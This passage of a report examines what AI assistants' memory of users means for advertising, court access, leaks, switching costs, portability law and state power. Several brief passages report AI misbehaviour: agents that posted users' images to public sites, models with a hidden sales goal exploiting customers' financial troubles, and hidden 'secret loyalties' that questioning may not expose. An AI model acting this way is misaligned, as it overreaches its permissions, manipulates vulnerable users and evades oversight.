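Schneider bases her hypothesis on chat transcripts that worried users have emailed to her, many of them about whether chatbots are conscious. People whose conversations were ordinary had no reason to write to her. She acknowledges that the sample is small and could mislead, and says only that she suspects a wider pattern. Similar people who ask similar questions might also reach similar conclusions without a chatbot.

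If she is right, the average change across all users could be misleading. Suppose half of the users move 2 points towards the driving charge and the other half move 2 points away from it. The average change is zero, but the assistant has moved everyone and left the two groups 4 points further apart. To test this, researchers could randomly turn memory on or off for people with similar profiles, ask them to discuss the same question, and see whether those with memory end up closer together. Schneider complains that companies give outside researchers almost no data on how chatbots affect their users, though Anthropic has since given a few teams limited access.

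## Who can use the accumulated knowledge, and for what?

A provider can use far more of its users' records than it shares with outside researchers. Courts and thieves can obtain records against the provider's wishes. Advertisers see very little of the records, but they can pay the provider to use the records on their behalf.

### The provider, its contractors and its successors

Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, the company may use people's conversations to answer them, personalise its services, watch for misuse and, unless they opt out, train its models. Some of this work involves human readers. The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей* (2026) relays a finding by the news site 404 Media that hundreds of people employed through OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations in a project code-named Lily. The finding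 doesn't show that any of these readers can look up a particular person, such as Nadia.

OpenAI also uses some personal data to advertise itself on other companies' sites. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that OpenAI shares details such as cookie IDs and email addresses with advertising partners to promote its products on sites such as Instagram. WIRED found that the setting allowing this was switched on for two free accounts but not for paying users. OpenAI says it doesn't share the content of chats.

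Other organisations can get access through the provider. If Nadia asked about her tablets on a business account, her employer's administrators might be able to read the conversation. If OpenAI merged with another company or went bankrupt, its policy would let it transfer personal data to a successor, so Nadia can't be sure who will hold her record in ten years.

### How ChatGPT selects an advertisement

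OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with adults in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, it had extended them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, according to Reuters. In August, advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, or less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users.

The ads are labelled and appear below answers for adults on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. More expensive plans have no ads. Free users can opt out of ads, but they then get fewer messages and lose some features.

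To place an ad, a business supplies the text, a web page to link to and "context hints", which describe the conversations the ad might suit. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model then interprets what the user wants from several turns of the conversation, and the system runs an auction. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" but gives no formula. In the usual version of such an auction, each ad's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will click. The highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough per click to match the runner-up:

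price per click = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's chance of a click) / winner's chance of a click

Suppose Nadia asks for ideas for redecorating her bedroom. A furniture shop bids $5 and has a 2% chance of a click, so its score is 0.10. A company that sells blackout blinds bids $3. If the system uses only the current conversation, it also gives the blinds a 2% chance, for a score of 0.06. The furniture shop wins and pays 0.06/0.02 = $3 per click.

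Now suppose the system also uses its stored memory of Nadia, which shows that she sleeps during the day. Its estimate of the chance that she will click the blinds ad rises to 4%, and the ad's score rises to 0.12, so the ad wins at 0.10/0.04 = $2.50 per click. OpenAI charges less for each click but gets more clicks, and its expected income from showing the ad rises from 6 cents to 10 cents. This invented example shows how a company can earn money from a user record without sharing it. The seller of blinds needn't learn that Nadia works nights, and Nadia may be glad of the suggestion.

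OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, and it accepts no political advertising. Nadia's questions about her tablets and the driving charge should therefore stay free of ads if the software recognises the subject. But this rule only covers where ads appear. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* lists past chats and memory among the signals that may influence personalised ads, with no matching exception for health.

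### Can earlier conversations influence ads?

In the United States, OpenAI personalises ads by default (Digiday, *OpenAI would like to remind marketers*, 2026). If memory is also on, OpenAI may use memories and recent chats to choose the ads. Users can turn off personalisation altogether or exclude only past chats and memory, but the current conversation still influences the ads they see.

Some reports seem to contradict this because Europe has different rules. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* states that ChatGPT does not yet use what it remembers to choose ads. That matches OpenAI's August notice to European users, which named the topic of the current chat and limited details such as general location and device type as the basis for ads, as quoted in PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads*. In October, OpenAI still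 told users that personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area (EEA) or Switzerland. A November copy of OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* also describes personalisation as unavailable there.

OpenAI's European policy already allows personalised ads, but only with consent. It also covers the UK, which OpenAI doesn't list among the places where personalisation is unavailable. People who refuse consent still see ads based on their current chat. Clara Westbrook, a privacy lawyer quoted in Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe*, worries that they may feel pressured to pay for an ad-free plan. The free plan without ads eases that pressure somewhat, though its users get fewer messages and features.

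Meta gives users less choice. On 16 December 2025, it began using people's conversations with its AI to select posts and ads on services such as Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's own example, someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups and ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to target ads. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Elsewhere, people could adjust their general ad preferences but could not opt out of this use of their AI chats.

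| Service and place | Can earlier AI conversations influence ads? | What can the user do? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, United States | Yes | Turn personalisation off |
| ChatGPT, EEA and Switzerland | No, as of November 2026 | Give or refuse consent once personalisation arrives |
| Meta AI, most other countries | Yes, since December 2025 | Adjust general ad preferences or avoid the AI |

Meta also uses the information further from where the user gave it. Ads in ChatGPT appear below its answers, but a remark to Meta's AI can change what the user sees in another app's feed, where they are less likely to connect it to the remark.

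### What advertisers learn, and what they contribute

OpenAI gives advertisers totals, such as how many people saw an ad, clicked on it or later bought something. Advertisers don't receive chats, memories, names or email addresses. In November, OpenAI began selling leftover ad space through two auction companies, but it still decides where each ad appears, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sumó a Magnite y PubMatic para vender los anuncios de ChatGPT* (2026).

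An advertiser can still infer something about a user's conversation from a click on its ad. For example, a lender could tell OpenAI that its ad suits conversations about debt, and link the ad to a web address that it uses nowhere else. Anyone who arrives at that address has probably been discussing debt, and if they give their name in a form, the lender can attach the guess to it. The guess will sometimes be wrong, because context hints only roughly determine where an ad will appear. I know of no documented case of this, but the advertising tools would allow it.

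Advertisers can also upload lists of their customers' email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. They can then target those people, exclude them, or bid up to ten times as much to reach them. 404 Media tested the system by buying two ads about OpenAI hiring people to read users' chats.

OpenAI lets an advertiser target a list only if it matches at least 25,000 users. It applies the same minimum to the audience that remains after exclusions. Otherwise an advertiser could target a large enough list, exclude everyone on it except one person, and advertise to that person alone.

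Advertisers may also send OpenAI information about what people buy. Part of this comes from a "pixel", code that advertisers put on their websites to report visits and purchases. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ad tracker may know what you do after you leave* describes an examination of 936 of these pixels by someone who publishes as Buchodi. ChatGPT can place a cookie that lasts a year in a person's browser, and sites with the pixel sent the cookie's identifier to OpenAI along with the address of the page. Some addresses revealed an interest in a medical condition or debt services. Buchodi couldn't verify one major part of the system, so the research doesn't prove that OpenAI adds this browsing to people's ChatGPT records.

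### Do ads affect the answers?

OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. According to its help page, the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and ChatGPT can't see an ad unless the user shares it. If the system works as described, advertisers have no direct way to change an answer. The evidence is OpenAI's own account, but outsiders could test part of it by asking the same shopping questions from similar accounts with and without ads.

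OpenAI used to state that ChatGPT chose its product recommendations independently and that OpenAI's partnerships didn't influence them. In November it removed that assurance and kept only the statement that the results are not ads, as AdExchanger's *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* reports. The new wording leaves room for commercial influence but doesn't show that there is any.

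In September, OpenAI also began testing "sponsored agents" with selected US advertisers. Few details about how they work are public, but OpenAI says that when someone messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only the messages sent to it directly. Nadia's record would therefore stay with OpenAI, but she could easily reveal the same things herself while asking about a product.

The promise that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers gives little protection in a conversation with an agent that a business pays for. In the customer-service experiment described earlier, models with a hidden sales goal used customers' money troubles to push a voucher. No published evidence shows OpenAI's sponsored agents doing this, but the experiment suggests testing them for it.

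### The intention economy

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, of the University of Cambridge, argue in *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024) that companies will move from selling people's attention to selling predictions of people's intentions. People tell assistants about their plans while still forming them. An assistant could infer what someone is about to want, sell that prediction to the highest bidder, and steer the conversation towards what the bidder sells. In one of their examples, an assistant recalls that a user feels overworked and offers to book a cinema ticket they had discussed.

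Chaudhary and Penn support the forecast partly with technology companies' statements about understanding users' intentions. This is weak evidence for a market, because in software "intent" often just means the action a user is asking for, which an assistant has to identify to do something like set an alarm.

ChatGPT's advertising now matches part of the forecast. Its system uses conversations to infer what users want, and advertisers bid to reach them. Samantha Jacobson, an OpenAI executive, told an advertising conference that "knowing who the person is, I think matters less" than what they are trying to do. Advertisers can also pay to have OpenAI show their ads to the people most likely to buy. But OpenAI doesn't give advertisers its predictions, and it says it doesn't steer conversations towards sponsors.

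Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, could bring practice closer to the forecast. The OpenAI employee who leads work on them said his dot had learned his family's tastes and suggests an outing every Sunday without being asked. A café or museum might pay well to be suggested. OpenAI told Digiday that it doesn't use information from dots to target ads, but it did not rule out putting ads in dots later (*OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*). The analyst Debra Aho Williamson expects ads aimed at AI agents to emerge from 2027.

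Predicting a purchase is also different from causing one. If the system shows an ad for blinds to people who were about to buy blinds, the ad may seem successful even if it changed nothing. OpenAI and outside companies are piloting tests that compare regions to measure what ads change, according to Asianet Newsable. The early results OpenAI cites, such as lower costs per new customer for WeightWatchers, don't show how many customers would have signed up anyway.

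### Personalised prices

An assistant could help a seller charge Nadia more if its records show that she is short of time or badly needs a product. There is no public evidence that sellers have set prices using chatbot records, but the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that pricing firms had tools that could use details such as location and browsing history to set individual prices.

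In December 2025, Consumer Reports and its partners published a study in which 437 volunteers checked prices on the grocery service Instacart. Some saw prices up to 23% higher than others did for the same item. Instacart said it varied prices at random, without using personal data, and it ended its price tests later that month. The study shows that a company can charge customers different prices without their noticing, but not that Instacart used what it knew about them to set prices.

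ChatGPT's customer lists let a business hide an offer from certain people. Search Engine Journal's *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting* gives the example of a subscription business that hides an introductory offer from existing customers. Those customers miss a discount because of what the business knows about them, but that information comes from the business's records, not their chats.

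### Courts and governments

OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but a court can override that. On 13 May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise delete, including chats users had deleted themselves. The order covered ordinary consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September, but it had to keep the data it had already saved under the order.

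The news organisations also wanted to examine how ChatGPT used their articles. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give them a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

The order did not make the conversations public, because a protective order limits who may see them and what those people may do with them. But if Nadia's conversations were in the sample, someone who knew the family might still recognise her, even without her name.

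Governments usually ask about particular people, but they can also start with a prompt and try to find out who wrote it. In October 2025, Forbes reported what seemed to be the first known US search warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Investigators were trying to identify the administrator of a child-abuse site, who had told an undercover agent about two harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT. They asked OpenAI for information about whoever had written them. This kind of request depends on the company being able to search across many users' records.

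Forbes reported that OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and provided data on 132 accounts. Those figures are small compared with its hundreds of millions of users at the time, and they predate much of ChatGPT's growth and its more detailed memory. They also don't show how much data OpenAI disclosed in response to each request.

OpenAI can also disclose data without a court order. Under its European policy, it may share personal data with authorities or other third parties, in compliance with the law, to protect people's safety or if it decides in its "sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. The policy doesn't show how often this happens.

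### Leaks and intruders

Intruders can get at stored conversations without permission or a legal reason, and sometimes without a password. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. Wiz did not show that criminals had read the conversations.

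In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents, working in its research environment, had posted images from ChatGPT users to public image-hosting sites (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had found 53 instances so far, all posted as links that weren't publicly listed. The hosting companies had removed most of the images.

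OpenAI wouldn't say whether the 53 leaked images showed real people or were AI-generated, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet*, though some headlines called them private photos. The agents got the images from data that OpenAI had set aside for training and evaluating models. That data had been through a process meant to remove names and other identifying details. The agents had not broken into users' accounts or memories.

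That process probably made it harder for a stranger to trace an image to the person who uploaded it. According to OpenAI, it also meant the company couldn't warn the people affected, because its technical approach and privacy policy prevented it from linking the images to them.

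## Does accumulated memory concentrate power in a few hands?

If Nadia dislikes what her provider does with her record, she can move to another service. But a new assistant wouldn't know about her shifts, her tablets or her mother's care, so she would have to explain them again. A user's *switching cost* is what she loses in time, usefulness or attachment by moving.

Some researchers expect memory to make it harder to switch assistants, until a few companies have lasting power. They argue that an assistant that knows Nadia works better for her, which makes it harder to leave, so she stays and tells it more, which improves it further. A company with many such users could then set terms for them, for businesses that want to reach them, and perhaps for governments.

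### Two theories of memory and power

In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) calls this loop "Network Effect 2.0". An ordinary network effect makes a service more valuable as more people join, as with telephones. Here, an assistant becomes more valuable to one user as its memory of her deepens, and the value grows faster than the memory. Brcic borrows two rules about networks to argue this. Metcalfe's law is based on the number of possible pairs among n members, n(n − 1)/2, and Reed's law on the number of possible groups of two or more, 2ⁿ − n − 1. If n is the number of facts an assistant remembers, 10 facts make 45 pairs and 1,013 groups, while 20 facts make 190 pairs and more than a million groups.

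Counting combinations doesn't measure their value, though. An assistant gains nothing from combining Nadia's shoe size with her sister's profession. Brcic says only that value could grow this way, and calls for research to measure it. The essay's evidence about individual users is mostly that Brcic prefers the assistant with the longest history of their conversations.

Brcic also argues that a foreign company that held the memories of a country's citizens could influence their choices and the public debate, and calls this a form of colonialism. The essay cites Cambridge Analytica as proof that such data can shift votes, but that case is weak evidence of any effect on voters.

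*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) examines the gap between what a firm and its customer can recall. In one example, a customer disputes a refused loan, and the provider cites archived conversations of which the customer has no comparable record. Dorri and Zwick argue that people forgive and change partly because both sides of a relationship forget, and that a firm with a permanent archive gains power even if it never misuses the archive. The gap depends on how long the firm keeps memories, how accurate they are, how easily it can search them and how well it can connect them. Dorri and Zwick predict that, unless customers can take their histories with them, a wider gap will make them less able to leave and will increase the leading firms' market share.

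Both papers are conceptual and report no measurements. The gap Dorri and Zwick describe is also narrower in today's assistants than their examples suggest. Nadia can reread her old chats, export them and ask a rival assistant to search them. Her provider's memory makes mistakes too. The provider has a clearer advantage in the inferences and usage data that it can see but doesn't show her.

### Does memory keep people from leaving?

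There is reasonable evidence that memory makes an assistant more useful for some tasks, but less evidence that it makes people stay with that assistant. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, a chatbot with memory was no more engaging than one without.

Brcic suggests measuring switching costs by how long a user needs to get equally good results from a new assistant, or by comparing how many users stay when the assistant has memory and when it doesn't. A provider could make the second comparison by switching memory on for a random half of new users.

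So far, the evidence that memory keeps users with one company is indirect. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* tells potential customers that they have "spent months teaching another AI" how they work. Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* likewise asserts that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep their history, but gives no figures. Companies apparently believe that memory discourages customers from switching, since otherwise they would have less reason to build tools for moving it.

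On the other hand, many people already use several assistants. The 170 active users in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used 2.83 assistants on average, and only 17.6% used just one. Of the 45 who used Claude, 14 had switched to it from another assistant. In the *LLMartini* (2025) survey, 93% of respondents used at least two models. Interviewees in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) combined assistants with different strengths, sometimes within a single task.

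These samples probably overstate how common it is to use several assistants. The first was unusually tech-savvy, the second came from researchers designing a tool for people who use several models, and the interviews were about using more than one. *Beyond Benchmarks* infers that switching costs are low, but using three assistants doesn't show that all three are easy to give up. Nadia might use one for spreadsheets and another for recipes, and still discuss her family only with a third that has their history in its memory.

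No single company has won the market yet. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in 2026, even though ChatGPT has had memory since 2024. But Google could promote Gemini through Android and its search engine, so Gemini's growth doesn't show that a small newcomer could do the same.

### One user for years, or many users at once

A provider can know a lot about one user or a little about many users. More data probably brings diminishing returns in both cases, though in different ways.

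In the earlier example of predicting whether Nadia acts on reminders, n observations of her leave k/(n + k) of the original uncertainty (the variance) about her habit. If k is 9, the first 9 observations halve the uncertainty and the first 81 reduce it to a tenth of its original level. Another 90 would only reduce it to a twentieth. A long record can still gain value by covering new subjects, but each new observation adds less about any one habit.

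Old information also loses value as people change. In Chen, Qin and Lin (2026), in *Beyond Provenance*, a formal model of the economics of AI memory, a person's preferences follow

ωₜ = ρωₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here ωₜ is the personal part of someone's preferences in period t, ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it carries over to the next period, and εₜ is random change. Over t periods, the correlation between old and new preferences falls to ρᵗ. If ρ were 0.9 per month, the correlation would be 0.28 after a year and 0.02 after three years, so a rival that had known Nadia for a few recent months could understand her current preferences nearly as well as an assistant that had known her for years. An allergy wouldn't fade like this, but she could tell a new assistant about it in one sentence. The 0.9 is my own illustration, and nobody has established the true rate for assistants.

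Chen and colleagues also show that a memory can't be more useful for making decisions than the history it is drawn from. Combining Nadia's facts in new ways may reveal something useful, but it can't add information that wasn't in her conversations. This makes the unlimited growth that Reed's law suggests implausible.

A provider has to quadruple a sample to halve the random error in an average. Anthropic has about 40 million customers, compared with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, but it could still run an experiment with a million people in each group. A larger user base helps most with rare cases. A problem that affects one person in a million would affect about 1,200 of ChatGPT's users and 40 of Anthropic's.

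Influence doesn't diminish in this way, because a change that sways a given share of users sways twice as many people on a service twice the size. A billion users may therefore add more to a company's power than to its knowledge.

### What an import moves and leaves behind

The software developer Willison (2026) noted on 1 March that Anthropic's tool for importing memories into Claude "is a prompt". According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the user pastes the prompt into her old assistant, which lists what it remembers about her, and she then pastes the list into Claude.

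Google launched a similar tool for Gemini the same month. It can also import a file of complete conversations (Google, *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). Google began extending the tool to Europe in late April (The Decoder, *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe*) and was still promoting it in November (Google, *ICYMI*, 2026).

| Part of the record | Does it move? |
|---|---|
| Facts and preferences the user stated | Usually, if the old assistant lists them and the new one keeps them |
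| Full conversations | Yes to Gemini, as an uploaded file; Claude's memory import takes pasted text |
| Inferences about the user | Only those the old assistant writes down |
| Connected email and calendars | No, but the user can often connect them again |
| Individually trained weights | No, because they fit only the old base model |
| What the provider learned from other users | No |

A new assistant may not keep everything a user transfers to it. Anthropic calls its memory import experimental and warns that Claude may not retain personal details unrelated to work, so Claude might drop what Nadia's old assistant had stored about her sister.

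An experiment in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) suggests that full conversations are worth more than a list of memories. Two small open models wrote notes on 48 invented histories, then each answered questions from the other's notes. Compared with using its own notes, swapping shifted accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points, up in one direction and down in the other. Averaged over both directions, the loss didn't pass the five-point threshold set in advance. About 80% of the errors with notes came from information the note-writing model had left out. Without the original histories, Goyal and Ray couldn't repair the notes well enough to restore 90% of normal performance in any of the 48 cases, but with the histories they succeeded in 34 cases in one direction.

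Importing memory from an old assistant can make switching worthwhile sooner. Suppose a rival assistant would save Nadia half an hour a month, but she would need five hours to teach it what her current one has stored about her. She would break even after ten months, or after two if an import cut the five hours to one.

But importing a record doesn't remove it from the old service. Until Nadia deletes the original, two companies have her account of the quarrel with her sister. Google also says it uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training its models, so users who switch give Google data that a competitor collected.

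Chen and colleagues find that, in their model, a company without competitors has no reason to make memories portable, but they leave open whether competition would change that. Companies hoping to win customers have built the import tools, which suggests that it can. In the model, wider portability could also eventually reduce the supply of useful memories, because people might share less if each new copy exposed them further. This result depends on the model's assumptions, and the paper doesn't test it on real users.

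Nadia could avoid much of the problem by keeping the record herself. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) argues that people can download their data from different services and give it to an AI agent of their choice. An open-weight model on her own computer could use the data without sending anything to a provider. The paper acknowledges that the cost and effort may put most people off, and that those who use a cloud service instead would still concentrate their data at a few AI companies.

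### What the law lets a user take

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people in the EU the right to receive the personal data they have "provided" to a company in a common machine-readable format and to pass it to another company. They can have the first company send it directly to the second where that is technically feasible. The right applies to data that is processed automatically on the basis of consent or a contract.

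In 2017, European data protection authorities interpreted "provided" to include data a company observes, such as a person's activity on a service, but not what the company infers from that data. So Nadia's messages should qualify, but a profile that software wrote from them may not. She can request a copy of the profile under the GDPR's separate right of access, but that right doesn't require the company to supply it in a format another assistant can use. Article 20 also bars transfers that harm other people's rights, which matters when a chat describes someone else.

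*Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues, 2025) argues that data portability rights still serve companies more than individuals, because data only moves from one company's store to another's. It proposes that people gather their data in a space they control and give services access to it there. Paulius Jurcys, one of the paper's four authors, has a commercial interest in this approach because he co-founded Prifina, a company that promotes it.

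The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring large "gatekeeper" companies to offer continuous, real-time data portability. It lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, but binds only companies and services the European Commission has designated.

Competition authorities have also acted on assistants, mainly over how they reach users. In September 2025, as part of the remedy for Google's illegal monopoly in search, US judge Amit Mehta barred the company from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. Google appealed. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp, and the European Commission opened its own investigation.

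None of these actions was about the memories an assistant keeps. The data-sharing order treats information from many users as a source of market power, but it concerns search. The cases suggest that control of phones and messaging apps is, for now, a better-documented barrier to competition than memory.

### Bargaining with sellers

A provider has more power over sellers when they can't reach its users elsewhere. In 2006 the economist Mark Armstrong described a "competitive bottleneck", in which each customer uses only one platform. Sellers must deal with that platform to reach her, so it can charge them high prices even while it competes hard for customers. If Nadia also uses Google and Instagram, the company selling blackout blinds can advertise to her there instead.

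ChatGPT's advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year in August 2026, while Google and Meta each sell well over $100 billion of advertising a year. OpenAI therefore doesn't yet seem to have their kind of power over sellers. It could gain that power if people let ChatGPT choose and buy things for them, because a shop that ChatGPT never suggested might lose sales without customers knowing the shop existed.

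### How a state could gain leverage over a provider

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes concentration of power as a systemic risk, which means it can develop without any single AI system behaving badly. A state could also pursue it deliberately. Providers need permission to operate, and many want government contracts, so a government has leverage over them.

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy controls. Rules China issued the same year require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. That order covers government purchases, but a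 provider might find it easier to change the model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government.

The more people consult an assistant about their decisions, the more a government could gain from controlling it. The government could ask for individual users' records, press the provider to make the assistant favour one side in its answers to every user, or have an insider secretly build it to serve the government's interests.

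A provider can also pressure a state by threatening to withdraw its service, because voters may be angry if they lose something they use every day. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in 2023 rather than pay publishers under a new law. Brcic expects companies to abandon small markets in the same way, and recommends that small countries form alliances. Croatia, where Brcic works, has fewer than 4 million people. Even if they all used ChatGPT every week, they would be about 0.3% of its users. The EU has about 450 million people, which gives it much more bargaining power.

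Brcic also wants major powers to keep citizens' memories in domestic data centres and develop their own models. That would reduce foreign influence, but it could give the home government easier access to those records. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the limits on that government.

The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech. But a month later it dismissed a case about officials' pressure on social media companies, because the people suing couldn't show that the pressure had caused their harm. Users of an AI assistant would face the same difficulty, since they would have trouble telling a slanted answer from any other.

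In January 2025, the Court also upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The Court relied on the government's concern about data collected from some 170 million Americans, and didn't need to decide whether the risk of covert influence would have been enough to justify the law. The US government can therefore force a change of ownership partly because of the data a service holds about its users, although this law applies only to apps controlled by foreign adversaries.

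To slant an assistant's answers in secret, a government would also need people inside the company to cooperate and keep quiet. Employees could refuse or tell journalists, and users could compare the answers with those of a foreign model. These obstacles are much weaker where the government controls the courts and the press, or blocks foreign assistants.

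## Which safeguards limit the combined risk?

If Nadia deletes her history, her provider has less about her to use, leak or sell. But the provider still knows almost as much about people who work nights, and the shared model still answers everyone as before. Other safeguards also reduce some risks more than others, so the table rates each by the stage it reaches.

| Safeguard | Collecting the record | Combining records | Use by others | Common bias | Leaving the service |
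|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and temporary chats | Partly | Hardly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Rewriting questions | Partly | Hardly | Partly | No | No |
| Local model | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Confidential computing | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | No | No |
| GDPR | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No | No | Partly | Rarely | No |
| China's rules | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
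| California's chatbot laws | For children | No | No | No | No |
| Audits with matched profiles | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Duty of loyalty (proposed) | Partly | Partly | If enforced | Partly | Partly |
| Independent researcher access | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |

Differential privacy and federated learning, described earlier, belong in the second column.

### What users can do for themselves

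Deleting a record prevents its future use, apart from the delays and leftover copies described earlier. It can't remove a conversation from model weights that the provider has already trained on it, or from a finished analysis.

It also does little to limit aggregate knowledge, even if a great many people do it. Suppose 99% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users deleted everything. The provider could still use the remaining 12 million to estimate what share of people act on a reminder. If the share is about half, the standard error is

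√(0.25/12,000,000) ≈ 0.00014, or 0.014 percentage points

The people who stayed might differ from those who left, which would trouble the provider more than the smaller sample.

The assistant makes no memories from a temporary chat, so these chats suit a single question about a sensitive subject. OpenAI has said it doesn't train on them but may keep them for up to 30 days for safety reasons. A memory summary lets Nadia correct mistakes, but only in the part of her record that it shows.

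Dash and colleagues, who studied ChatGPT's saved memories, also built Attribution Shield, a tool that checks a question before it reaches the provider. It predicts what memory the question could produce, warns the user if that memory would be sensitive, and suggests another wording. For example, it suggests replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

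The paper reports that over 94% of the rewritten questions prevent attribution to the user, but this figure comes from a small and fairly easy test. The researchers took about 36 questions that had led ChatGPT to save a memory, and asked GPT-4o whether the original or the rewritten version of each revealed less about the user's personal actions. It chose the rewritten version 94.4% of the time when the tool's model had extra training, and 100% of the time when the model had only seen examples. Two of the researchers also judged the questions and got similar results. GPT-4o may have favoured the rewritten versions because it had also written the rewordings that the tool learned from.

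A reworded question can reveal less than the original but still reveal a good deal. Someone who asks three times in a week how to quit cannabis probably smokes it, however they word the question. The researchers didn't test whether ChatGPT would save a memory from the reworded questions, or whether a model could still guess the truth about the user.

The rewritten questions kept their usefulness in 87% to 91% of cases, according to the same two researchers. The loss is probably greatest for personal advice. Nadia can ask in general terms whether blood-pressure tablets cause dizziness, but the best answer depends on which tablets she takes and when she started them. She might also tire of the warnings, since GPT-4o flagged something to reword in more than half of the volunteers' messages.

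Software could make privacy decisions for users. Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025), in *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, held focus groups with 11 experts and 26 potential users about an imaginary assistant that would do this. Participants liked the time it would save but wanted to be able to overrule it, and users wanted a "kill switch" to get their data deleted. Participants disagreed about whether it should learn from their behaviour, because it would have to watch them to protect their privacy. The users all came from a Dutch law faculty and had no working product to try, so the study is weak evidence of what most people would accept.

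### Keeping the record from the provider

A local model runs on the user's own computer or phone, so its developer doesn't have to see the questions, the answers or the record. At half a byte per weight, a model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. The largest models need hundreds of gigabytes, so Nadia would probably have to accept a less capable assistant. If she let it search the web, the search company would still see her searches. Anyone who took the laptop might also get the whole record.

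Running a model locally doesn't remove a slant in its weights. If a million people download the same model and it is slanted against the driving charge, the answers they get will all be slanted the same way. The correlation ρ from the earlier example doesn't depend on where the model runs.

The developer would have less power in other respects. It couldn't see how users reacted, so it couldn't learn which slant worked best, and it couldn't change their assistants unless users installed an update. Researchers could also test the same file for as long as they liked, although the experiments with secret loyalties suggest that questioning a model may not expose a well-hidden bias.

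*Confidential computing* is meant to provide similar secrecy on a provider's servers. A special chip keeps a program's memory encrypted while the program runs, so that the server's administrators can't read it. Before Nadia's device sends a question, the chip sends her device a fingerprint of the loaded software, signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches one on a published list, her device encrypts the question so that only that program can read it. Apple introduced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and Google announced one in 2025.

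The provider can still see when Nadia connects and roughly how much she sends. Any memories the program saves stay private only if the provider cannot get the key. An approved program could also analyse many users' records and release only the totals, so confidential computing may allow aggregate knowledge while hiding individual conversations.

The protection can also be broken. In 2025, researchers defeated it on Intel and AMD chips using less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to the server. Whoever runs the data centre has that access.

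The published fingerprints also prevent the provider from secretly giving Nadia a different version from everyone else, as long as they cover the weights and the system prompt and everyone's device checks the same list. But a fingerprint only identifies a model, so a biased model on the list would still pass the check.

### Access and erasure under the GDPR

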